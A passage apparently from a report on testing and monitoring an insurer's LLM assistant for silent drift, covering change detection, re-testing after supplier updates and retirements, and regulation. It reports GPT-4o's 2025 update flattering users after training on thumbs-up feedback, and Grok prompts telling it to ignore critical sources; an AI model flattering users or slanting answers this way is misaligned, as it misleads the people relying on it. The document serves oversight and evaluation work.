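| The right answers | A court rules that a neighbour's daily visits make a home occupied | Newly graded answers and disputed claims |

Badagi and colleagues call continuous regression testing the only reliable defence against silent degradation when a supplier updates a model. The testing repeats the same saved questions, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the system. It therefore cannot reveal a change in what policyholders ask. Suppose again that the assistant gets 10% of questions about empty homes wrong and 0.5% of the rest. If questions about empty homes rise from 2% to 6% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 0.69% to 1.07%. The assistant now fails its requirement, but its score on the saved questions has not changed.

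A change in the right answers is even harder to notice. After the court ruling, the assistant's answer and the saved reference answer are both still "not covered", so the test passes although both are wrong. The claims team will probably hear of the ruling before the testers do, so the insurer needs a way for the claims team to tell the testers about such changes. Each reference answer should also have a review date.

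### What suppliers have disclosed

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed most of the company's own checks but made the model unusually sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

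OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company thinks the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

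OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. An agreeable model could easily make the insurer's assistant worse, for example by going along with a policyholder who writes "I assume I'm covered?" Saved questions with neutral wording might not reveal this problem.

Changes to a supplier's machines can also make answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread requests across its machines increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. The other two bugs disrupted the choice of the next token. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English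 questions, and the other sometimes discarded the most probable token.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), published on its status page, reported on 12 September that engineers had found the causes, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

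The insurer would have struggled to notice the early stage too. Suppose a misrouted question has a 5% chance of a wrong answer instead of the usual 0.8%. In the early stage, when 0.8% of questions were misrouted, the overall error rate would have risen only from 0.80% to 0.83%. In the worst hour, when 16% were misrouted, it would have reached 1.47%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a few policyholders could have received most of the bad answers.

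xAI had three incidents in 2025 with the instructions given to its chatbot Grok on the social network X. In February, users found a line in the system prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee and said the company had removed the line once people pointed it out, as Fortune (2025) reported. Users could find it because they were able to read Grok's system prompt.

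On 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. xAI then promised to publish its prompts on GitHub. It also planned a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers that automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

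Less than two months later, an update to the software surrounding the model brought old instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. A published prompt helps outsiders only if it contains every instruction the model receives, and here the instructions came in through the surrounding software.

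In the 2026 case closest to the insurer's situation, a product changed while its underlying model stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces a month of complaints to three changes in the company's coding tool and related products. The changes did not affect the API, which the insurer would use.

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
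- On 26 March, it began clearing the model's earlier reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat at every later turn, which left the model forgetful until a fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed this four days later.

The word limit had gone through several weeks of internal testing without any sign of harm. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after it ran a broader set, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. The insurer could make the same mistake if it measures only whether policyholders like the answers. An answer about burst pipes that leaves out the 30-day limit is shorter, and might score higher for that reason.

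User complaints helped expose several of these problems. Programmers notice when a coding tool becomes forgetful, and anyone can spot Thai characters in an English answer. Policyholders are much less likely to notice a missing exclusion, so the insurer cannot rely as much on their complaints.

### Tracking a model's probabilities

Early attempts to detect changes from outside used ordinary test questions. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. Critics pointed out that some of the measures made changes in behaviour look like losses of skill. The prime-number test at first contained only primes, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" seemed to have lost the ability to recognise them. The coding test counted working programs as failures because the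 newer version put formatting marks around them. Chauvin and colleagues add that the two versions were openly different and that the approach needs thousands of queries.

Their own method, log probability tracking, uses the probabilities a model gives to tokens. A log probability is the natural logarithm of one of these, so a probability of 0.97 becomes −0.03 and 0.03 becomes −3.5. Suppose an update raises the chance that an answer begins by promising cover from 3% to 4%. A tester who sees only the text would need about 2,000 answers to notice this reliably, even knowing the old rate exactly. The log probability rises from −3.5 to −3.2, and a few responses may be enough to show the change.

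The method compares two periods, say March and June, in five steps.

1. Send the prompt "x" to the endpoint $N$ times in each period. Ask for one token of output and the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Hosts that support this return between 5 and 20.
2. List every token that appears in any response. Where a response lacks one of them, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that response, since the missing token cannot have been likelier than that.
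3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Find the gap between the two averages for each token, ignoring its sign, and average the gaps.
5. Check how often chance alone would produce a result that large.

The fourth step gives the test statistic:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens on the list, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods.

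The last step uses a permutation test because log probabilities fluctuate even when nobody changes the model. The test pools all $2N$ responses, then repeatedly shuffles them into two random groups of $N$ and recalculates $S$. If the model has not changed, the labels "March" and "June" are interchangeable, and the real $S$ should be typical of the shuffled values. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an $S$ at least as large as the real one.

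Suppose the insurer collects four responses in each period and only two tokens appear. The first token averages −0.50 in March and −0.62 in June, and the second averages −1.20 and −1.04, so $S$ is $(0.12 + 0.16)/2 = 0.14$. Suppose also that the March and June values do not overlap for either token. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference this large. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 2.9%, so the insurer would conclude at the usual 5% level that something had changed.

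Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five small open-weight models. They made 58 altered versions of each by training it slightly further, removing some of its weights or adding random noise. They then measured how often each detection method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Log probability tracking did so 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a set of algebra questions. The margins of error overlap, so log probability tracking may not be more accurate, but it is much cheaper. One request an hour costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

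### Changes found on commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months in 2025. They had no way to know when an endpoint had really changed, so they used a strict rule. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

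The rule flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. The table counts watching time in endpoint-years, where one endpoint watched for a year counts as one:

| Company | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Seven others, mainly serving open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |

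Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which partly explains the imbalance, but the rate was also higher for those models. Even when the weights are public, a company that rents the model from a host may get a different configuration from one month to the next. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

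Some of the 37 changes may be trivial. On one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Two others appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same model, so they may be duplicates.

The result for OpenAI is only partly reassuring, because zero changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is still consistent with a true rate of about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. The rule also ignored small shifts, since an $S$ of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The method can detect far smaller changes in the laboratory, but the field study was not set up to flag them.

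Ristea and Mavroudis found 129 fingerprints for the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o within two months, while log probability tracking found no change in that snapshot between June and December 2025. Both results may be right, because the studies cover different periods and a new fingerprint need not mean different answers. Averaging could also hide the rotation among fingerprints. If an endpoint constantly switches between many configurations, two neighbouring days contain roughly the same mixture and their averages match, so a steady average does not prove that a single configuration answered every request.

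Averaging would also have hidden the early stage of Anthropic's routing bug. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, 24 hourly requests would have had about an 18% chance of including at least one misrouted request.

Many customers cannot use the method because their model's host does not return log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts, only 164 (23%) returned them. A one-letter prompt can also miss changes that affect only longer answers or particular subjects. For example, a new filter that blocks questions about ransomware cover would probably not block the prompt "x".

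### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method for detecting model changes without needing log probabilities. The method looks for border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the model's output.

A model gives each token a score before turning the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens matter and the first scores higher by $g$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

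$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

When two tokens have equal scores, each has a 50% chance. Suppose a tiny update raises the first token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises to 50.25%, too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%, so the model almost never gives the other answer. A prompt with a clear favourite can't reveal such an update, because at low temperature the model gives the same answer before and after it.

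Exact ties are fairly common in practice because of limited numerical precision and run-to-run variation, although in theory they should be extremely rare. The researchers find them by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping any that produce different outputs. They then sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. For every later check, they send each prompt three times and compare the results with the reference.

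Suppose each of the five prompts originally gave two answers equally often, and each check runs every prompt three times. If the model hasn't changed, a given prompt will still give three identical answers a quarter of the time, so that result alone is weak evidence of drift. All five prompts will do so in only about one in 1,000 checks.

In a laboratory test on nine small models, the method scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one 90% of the time, at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 88% and cost $67 a year. The researchers also searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these, showing that the host had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters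 to a different model with 14 billion. The trial used cheap endpoints, so its rate of change may not apply to the more expensive models an insurer might choose.

Neither method can show the insurer whether a change matters. Both can react to a single small step of further training, which might not alter any answer about burst pipes. They also cannot distinguish a new model from new serving software. They are useful as a cheap alarm that helps the insurer decide when to spend money on running its own test questions. Even when there is no alarm, the insurer still needs to check the answers, because policyholders' questions and the right answers can change while the model stays the same.

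### Counting wrong answers

The most direct way to find out whether answers have become worse is to keep grading random samples of them. This can reveal all four kinds of drift if the graders know the current rules, but it is slow when errors are rare.

Suppose the insurer wants to notice when the error rate rises from 1% to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise. The usual formula gives the number of answers to grade:

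$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is 1% and $p_1$ is 2%. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The result is about 800 answers. The insurer would raise an alarm at 13 or more wrong answers in 800. Because errors come in whole numbers, the chance of a false alarm is about 6% instead of 5%.

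At 100 graded answers a day, this takes eight days. The assistant answers about 11,400 questions in that time, so policyholders receive about 230 wrong answers before the insurer notices. The grading takes five hours a day at three minutes an answer. Smaller rises take much longer to detect:

| Error rate rises from 1% to | Answers to grade | Days at 100 a day | Wrong answers given by then |
|---|---|---|---|
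| 1.5% | About 2,800 | 28 | About 600 |
| 2% | About 800 | 8 | About 230 |
| 3% | About 240 | 2 to 3 | About 100 |

A small rise can therefore do more harm than a large one before anyone notices it.

Eight days is also a somewhat favourable estimate, because it assumes that the rise begins just as the graders start a new batch of 800. If it begins halfway through a batch, the answers from before the rise dilute the evidence. Even when the timing is right, a batch will fail to reveal the rise one time in five, and the insurer will have to wait for the next. An assistant that stays at exactly 1% will also set off two or three false alarms a year.

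A running total, such as CUSUM, can replace the fixed batches. Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM as a possible improvement to their own detector. To detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, it adds 0.69 to the total for each wrong answer and subtracts 0.01 for each right one, but the total never falls below zero. These amounts come from comparing how likely each result is at the two rates. About 68 right answers cancel out one wrong one, so the total stays low at an error rate of 1% and tends to climb at 2%. The insurer can choose the alarm level by simulating how often an assistant with a 1% error rate would reach it.

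A judge model can speed up detection much more. The earlier judge catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If people checked every flag, they would confirm about 26 errors every two days at a 1% error rate and about 51 at 2%, a difference too large to blame on chance. Checking the flags would take between 14 and 19 hours a week, compared with 35 for the random sample.

This works only while the judge keeps catching the same share of errors. If the assistant starts making a new kind of mistake that the judge misses, the number of confirmed errors could stay the same or fall. The judge's own model could also change. The insurer should therefore also have people grade a smaller random sample without the judge's help, and track the judge's endpoint as well as the assistant's.

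### Practical difficulties

Many organisations do not yet have settled ways to monitor these systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on the subject in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers. It lists problems but does not measure how common each one is, and it offers few solutions.

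Participants complained that they lacked reliable reference answers for live use. The report cites research by Dolin and colleagues, who found that correct labels often arrive late, cost too much or never arrive. The insurer eventually learns the right answer to some questions when the claims team decides a policyholder's claim, but that can take months.

Setting a baseline and deciding how large a change should trigger action are also difficult. Suppose the insurer's March figure of 0.8% came from eight errors in 1,000 answers. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.35% to 1.6%. If a later sample shows 1.2%, the insurer cannot confidently conclude that the assistant has become worse. Comparing new results with the insurer's 1% requirement is safer than comparing them with an uncertain baseline.

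Logs from different parts of a system can be hard to combine. For the insurer, the question may be in the website's log, the retrieved passages in the search software's log and the model name in the supplier's response. Giving each question an ID number that appears in all three makes it much easier to tell which part changed. Workshop participants also had trouble reconciling useful monitoring with privacy.

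User feedback is a weak substitute for grading. One participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. People may also change how they use a system as they get used to it, which another participant called "interpretive drift". If policyholders come to trust the assistant because it handles simple questions well, they may start asking it harder ones, and its error rate could rise.

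Cost and staffing also came up repeatedly. The automatic checks on the insurer's model cost a few dollars a year, but the graders need to understand insurance, and someone has to maintain the reference answers and interpret the alarms. According to Rao and colleagues, some participants were unclear about what their organisations planned to do when monitoring detected an anomaly. The insurer should decide how it will respond before release, including who can switch the assistant off at night or over a weekend. At a 2% error rate, each day of delay adds about 29 wrong answers.

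## Deciding what to re-test when something changes

When the insurer learns of a change, whether from an alarm, a supplier's notice or its own developers, it has to decide how much of its earlier testing is still valid. Repeating all of it would take people well over a hundred hours. If the insurer repeats too little, policyholders may discover before it does that the assistant no longer meets its 1% limit.

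### Why engineers can re-test part of an ordinary program

Suppose the insurer raises the surcharge for drivers under 26 in its premium calculator. Its tracing records link that requirement to one function and a dozen tests. An engineer looks for other code that uses the function's result, then re-runs the dozen tests and the tests for that code, but no others. A quotation for a 40-year-old never runs the changed line, so its old test result is still valid.

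The assistant's system prompt has no such boundary. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so an added sentence can shift the probabilities in any answer, including answers on subjects the sentence doesn't mention. For example, a request for a warmer tone might make an answer less likely to open with "not covered". A new model is a bigger change because it replaces the weights used in every calculation.

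A change to some policy documents can affect answers that depend on others, because the search returns only a few passages. Suppose it returns four and the insurer adds its travel policies to the index. The question about a pipe that burst during a five-week holiday may now match a travel clause on long trips, which takes fourth place from the paragraph on empty homes. The model then no longer receives that paragraph, even though nobody edited it.

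When documents are added, the insurer can still do some of the old tracing, because it runs the search software itself. It can run a week's 10,000 logged questions through the old and new indexes and have a program list those that get different passages. If there are 300, the re-test can concentrate on them. For the other 9,700, the model receives exactly the same input as before, so the new documents cannot have changed those answers.

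A prompt edit allows no such shortcut, and even a small one may require rerunning the whole regression set (the saved questions with agreed grading). This is less work than it sounds, because a program can do most of the grading if the assistant returns its decision, limit and excess as separate fields.

### What each kind of change should trigger

Badagi and colleagues describe three scenarios. In the first, a team adopts a new model, or adds a fallback model, and leaves its prompts alone. Another model may follow the same instruction more strictly or interpret an ambiguous one differently, so Badagi and colleagues want every prompt re-tested, even if the change seems safe because nobody has touched the application. Many applications use several prompts to answer one question, such as one to rewrite the question for search and another to write the answer. A fault in an early step can lower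 the quality of later ones without causing an error message.

In the second scenario, the prompt changes but the model stays the same. Badagi and colleagues treat this like a code change, which has to pass its tests before developers merge it. The tests cover the edited prompt and any later prompt that depends on its output.

Badagi and colleagues consider it riskiest to change the model and the prompts at once, which teams often do because an upgrade seems a good time to tidy the prompts. If the assistant's error rate then rose from 0.8% to 1.5%, nobody would know which change to reverse. They recommend testing the new model with the old prompts first and changing the prompts afterwards. That takes an extra round of testing, and the first round may understate the new model's performance, since old prompts often contain workarounds for the old model's quirks. The insurer should probably use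 the first round to find problems and apply the pass mark only to the second.

After a model change, the first questions to re-test are those that an earlier prompt edit fixed. If a developer added "check how long the home was empty" to the prompt to correct the burst-pipe answer, the new model may need a different instruction.

Badagi and colleagues set minimum scores for changes to the search and treat two as non-negotiable. These two measure whether the search found everything the answer needed and whether the retrieved passages support the answer. They also recommend running the full set of prompt tests at least daily and flagging any prompt whose score falls by more than 5% in a week. That threshold is too loose for the insurer. If correct answers fell from 99% to 95%, the drop would not be flagged, even though the assistant would be making five times as many errors as its requirement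 allows.

The three scenarios leave out changes in how people use a system. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes one in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (November 2026). A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing problems, and staff approved each rating. At one site, the tool rated every problem medium or low. It had been trained on a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, and the tool gave low ratings when it did not find words such as "sterile". Each rating looked plausible alone, and Bhandari's team saw the pattern only when it compared several months of ratings by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at any site it was not trained on.

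For the insurer, the triggers might look like this:

| Change | What to re-test |
|---|---|
| Corrected policy document | Questions that now retrieve different passages, after an underwriter updates the reference answers |
| New search software | Whether the search finds the deciding clause for each saved question, then the whole regression set |
| Edited system prompt | The whole regression set in one wording, plus a sample of rewordings |
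| New model or fallback | The whole regression set, the wording test, the confidence thresholds and the stored responses used to detect drift |
| New users or type of policy, such as landlords' insurance | A fresh random sample of their questions |
| Court ruling or new law | The reference answers for the affected clauses, then those questions |

The regression set is good for finding damage, but the insurer still needs new questions to support its 1% claim.

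### When the supplier retires the model

Using a dated snapshot of a model postpones a change of model until the supplier withdraws that snapshot. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It may shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Notice also depends on the host. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most models launched on Amazon's Bedrock service since 7 September 2026 get six months' notice, and the rest get 45 days.

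Recent retirements show how much the notice varies:

| Model | Notice | Retirement | Days | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | They fail |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | They fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | They fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |

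OpenAI gave three months' notice before retiring GPT-4.1, half of the six months its policy seems to promise, and its list of deprecated models doesn't include a reason. Customers objected on OpenAI's developer forum, where one started a thread asking the company to keep the model until there is "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement".

The dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. As recently as 18 September, Google wrote that its 2.5 models were not deprecated. A newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, became generally available on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, Google announced in a single release-note entry that the model was deprecated and that requests for it now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

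If requests fail, the assistant goes offline and policyholders notice at once. Rerouting is worse for assurance because the service keeps running under the name of the model the insurer tested, but on a model it has never tested. The insurer should read its supplier's notices every week and switch models before the change takes effect, if the supplier gives a date.

When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, but its newer models reject any temperature other than the default. An insurer that had set the temperature to zero and switched directly would have to change the model and a setting together, much like the riskiest of the three scenarios. It could instead remove the setting while still running the old model, test that version, and then switch models, but the extra round of testing would have to fit within a nine-week deadline.

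Companies that built more on a supplier's tools have more to replace. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, which customers trained further on their own examples, shut down with the original on 14 January 2027. OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning to its remaining customers eight days earlier, so some may have to recreate their model's behaviour with prompts. OpenAI is also due to shut down Evals, its tool for testing applications, on 30 November 2026. A customer who keeps a regression set there has to move the tests as well as the application, so the insurer should keep its questions and grades in its own files.

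If everything passed first time, the insurer's graders would need 15 hours for 299 questions and 75 for the full wording test. Those 90 hours are manageable once a year for one assistant, but a company with 20 assistants would need 1,800. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for newer ones. A newer model may well be more accurate, but the insurer still has to re-test to find out whether that holds for its own policies.

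### Comparing the old version with the new

Before switching, OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models. How many they need depends on the difference they want to detect. Suppose the old version answers 95% of questions correctly and the new one 93%. With different questions for each version, a 5% limit on false alarms in either direction and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each version needs about

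$$n = (1.96 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

questions, where $p_1$ is 0.95 and $p_2$ is 0.93. The result is $7.85 \times 0.1126 / 0.0004$, or about 2,200. At three minutes an answer, grading both versions would take some 220 hours.

Much of that effort goes on luck in the choice of questions, since one version may simply get a harder set. Giving both versions the same questions removes this problem. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements count. Let $b$ be the share of questions that only the old version gets right and $c$ the share that only the new one does. The number of questions needed is then about

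$$n = (1.96 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

The gap $b-c$ is still 2 percentage points, but the total falls as the versions agree more often:

| Only the old version right | Only the new version right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6.65% | 4.65% | About 2,200 |
| 5% | 3% | About 1,560 |
| 3% | 1% | About 780 |

In the top row, the two versions' errors are unrelated, so testing both on the same questions doesn't reduce the number needed. Usually the errors overlap, because an ambiguous clause or a missing passage misleads both versions. But if the new version corrected every old mistake and made new ones on 7% of questions, the comparison would need about 2,350 of them.

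Suppose that, out of 800 questions, a new version gets 24 wrong that the old version got right, and eight right that the old version got wrong. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.7% of the time.

A 300-question regression set detects only large differences. If five questions got worse and none got better, chance could explain the result, because five changes would all go the same way 6.3% of the time even if the two versions were equally good. Six would meet the usual 5% threshold, at 3.1%, but six questions are 2% of the set. The insurer's error rate could therefore double from 1% to 2% without the comparison showing it. Detecting that increase reliably would take about 1,560 questions, assuming that only the old version was right on 1.5% of them and only the new version on 0.5%.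 Finding no significant difference in a small comparison is therefore poor evidence that the two versions are equally good.

When a supplier forces the change, the insurer can't keep the old version, however well it performs. The new version has to meet the 1% limit on its own, for example by answering 299 fresh questions without a mistake. Comparing the two versions still helps the insurer find which answers to repair, and it can do this after the old model is gone if it saved that model's graded answers.

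### Three regulatory approaches

Regulators in other industries have also had to decide what happens to an approval when a model changes. None of the three sets of rules below covers an insurer's chatbot, but each contains an option the insurer could copy.

The European Union's draft Annex 22, on AI in medicines manufacture, allows only static models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Static models do not keep learning in use, and the draft also requires them to give the same output whenever they get the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used" for critical work. In other work, qualified people have to check that the outputs suit their purpose. The manufacturer also has to assess whether any change to the model, the system or the process calls for a re-test, and justify any decision not to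 re-test. The consultation closed in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. European regulators hoped to finish the text by the end of 2026, but according to Pharmaceutical Online it was still a draft on 4 November.

The best argument for freezing is that the test results then apply to the product in use, and nobody has to guess whether a change matters. Patients can't tell from a tablet that a model misjudged its batch, so the factory has to catch the error. But freezing rules out language models for critical work, even where one might outperform the existing process, and every improvement has to be reassessed. Freezing also doesn't help when circumstances change. Bhandari's tool could have stayed the same and still misjudged the packaging site.

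The FDA lets medical device makers get some changes approved in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The test protocol covers the data, any retraining, the pass marks and how updates reach users. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For example, a maker of scan-reading software might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner and specify how many tumours the new version must find.

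This approach has a statistical advantage, because the manufacturer commits to its pass mark before it sees the results. Patients also get improvements sooner. But the manufacturer has to foresee the change and control it, so it cannot describe an update that a model supplier has not announced. A change outside the plan may need a fresh submission. Writing the plan also takes time and money, which are wasted if the manufacturer never makes the changes.

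American bank regulators rely on continuing validation. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026, SR 26-2), which is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. A bank normally validates a model before using it, then keeps comparing its outputs with real outcomes as products, customers and markets change. The effort depends on how much the bank relies on the model. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely in the meantime.

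The guidance allows for vendors that withhold their code, data or methods, but it still calls for the bank to understand a bought-in model's design and performance, have someone validate it, and monitor whether it remains accurate and fit for purpose. The strongest point in favour of continuing validation is that it can work even when the buyer cannot see inside the model. It also covers changes in the world as well as in the software.

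The drawback is that a bank must keep doing this work indefinitely. The Federal Reserve also states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards, although supervisors can still act on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software. It would therefore cover neither the insurer's premium calculator, which is too simple, nor its assistant, which is too new.

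That leaves banks without specific advice on the systems they are probably most unsure about, a gap criticized in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. In July, the consultancy CRA (2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

The insurer cannot freeze a model that its supplier will retire, but it can borrow from the other two approaches. Retirement is one of the most predictable changes it faces, so it can agree the tests, pass marks and order of work for the next model now, before anyone favours a particular replacement. Continuing validation then covers unannounced changes.

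### Safety cases that change with the evidence

An assurance case, the documented argument that a system meets its claims, usually describes the system on the day its authors signed it. Lee and colleagues build on proposals for dynamic safety cases, which connect claims to live measurements. Each claim has a measurement, a limit and a consequence for crossing that limit. Part of the insurer's case might look like this:

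| Claim | Live measurement | If the measurement fails |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant still uses the configuration the insurer tested | Model name in each response and a daily check for changes | Treat the model's test results as out of date and rerun the regression set |
| The search finds the clause that decides the question | Daily search for every saved question | Re-test the questions that lost their clause |
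| At most 1% of answers misstate the cover | Running total of errors in graded samples | Grade a larger sample and look for the cause |
| The reference answers are correct | Review dates and rulings reported by the claims team | Have an underwriter revise them, then grade the affected answers again |

This restores some of what tracing provides in ordinary software. The insurer can't trace a prompt edit to the answers it will affect, but it can trace each test result to the claims that depend on it. If the supplier retires the model, the case shows which evidence is no longer valid. The insurer has to measure the error rate again and rerun the wording test, but the check that the search finds the right clauses is still valid.

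Lee and colleagues propose three software tools. A "builder" would help developers update the case after each round of testing, a "validator" would help regulators or accredited assessors check it, and a "registry" would keep approved versions for later audits. An auditor would then not have to compare two long documents by hand to find out what changed between March and June.

The weak point of a live case is the link between a measurement and the claim it supports. If a court ruling makes the reference answers wrong, every automatic check can still stay within its limits. A live case is also only as fast as its slowest measurement, and graded samples take about eight days to reveal a doubling of the error rate from 1% to 2%. A program can withdraw a claim as soon as a number crosses its limit, but before the insurer restores the claim, someone who understands both the policies and the tests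 has to judge whether the new evidence supports it.

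## Deciding what the system may be relied on to do

The insurer now has the three things it needs before release: test results, a way to notice when the assistant gets worse, and a plan for re-testing it after a change. Without monitoring, nobody would notice when the test results went out of date, and an alarm is little use if nobody has decided how to respond. The insurer can also let policyholders rely on the assistant for some tasks and not others, depending on the harm a wrong answer could do.

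| Task | Likely result of a wrong answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and quoting a clause | The policyholder reads the wrong paragraph | Release |
| Explaining whether the policy covers a loss | The policyholder never claims, or expects money that does not come | Release with automatic checks |
| Confirming cover before someone leaves home for five weeks | An uninsured loss that the right answer might have prevented | Staff confirm the answer |
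| Deciding a claim | The insurer wrongly refuses or pays | The claims team decides |

A disclaimer under each answer does not replace these limits. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about bereavement fares, although the correct rules were elsewhere on the airline's website.

### What conventional methods still cover

Much of the assistant is ordinary software, and testers can check it in the usual way. Badagi and colleagues put these checks at the base of their five-layer testing scheme, where they run without calling the model. A fault found there takes almost no effort to locate.

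| Part | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | The search reads only the logged-in customer's documents | Request another customer's policy and confirm that nothing comes back |
| Calculations | Code counts the days a home was empty | Compare the results with worked examples, including 30 and 31 days |
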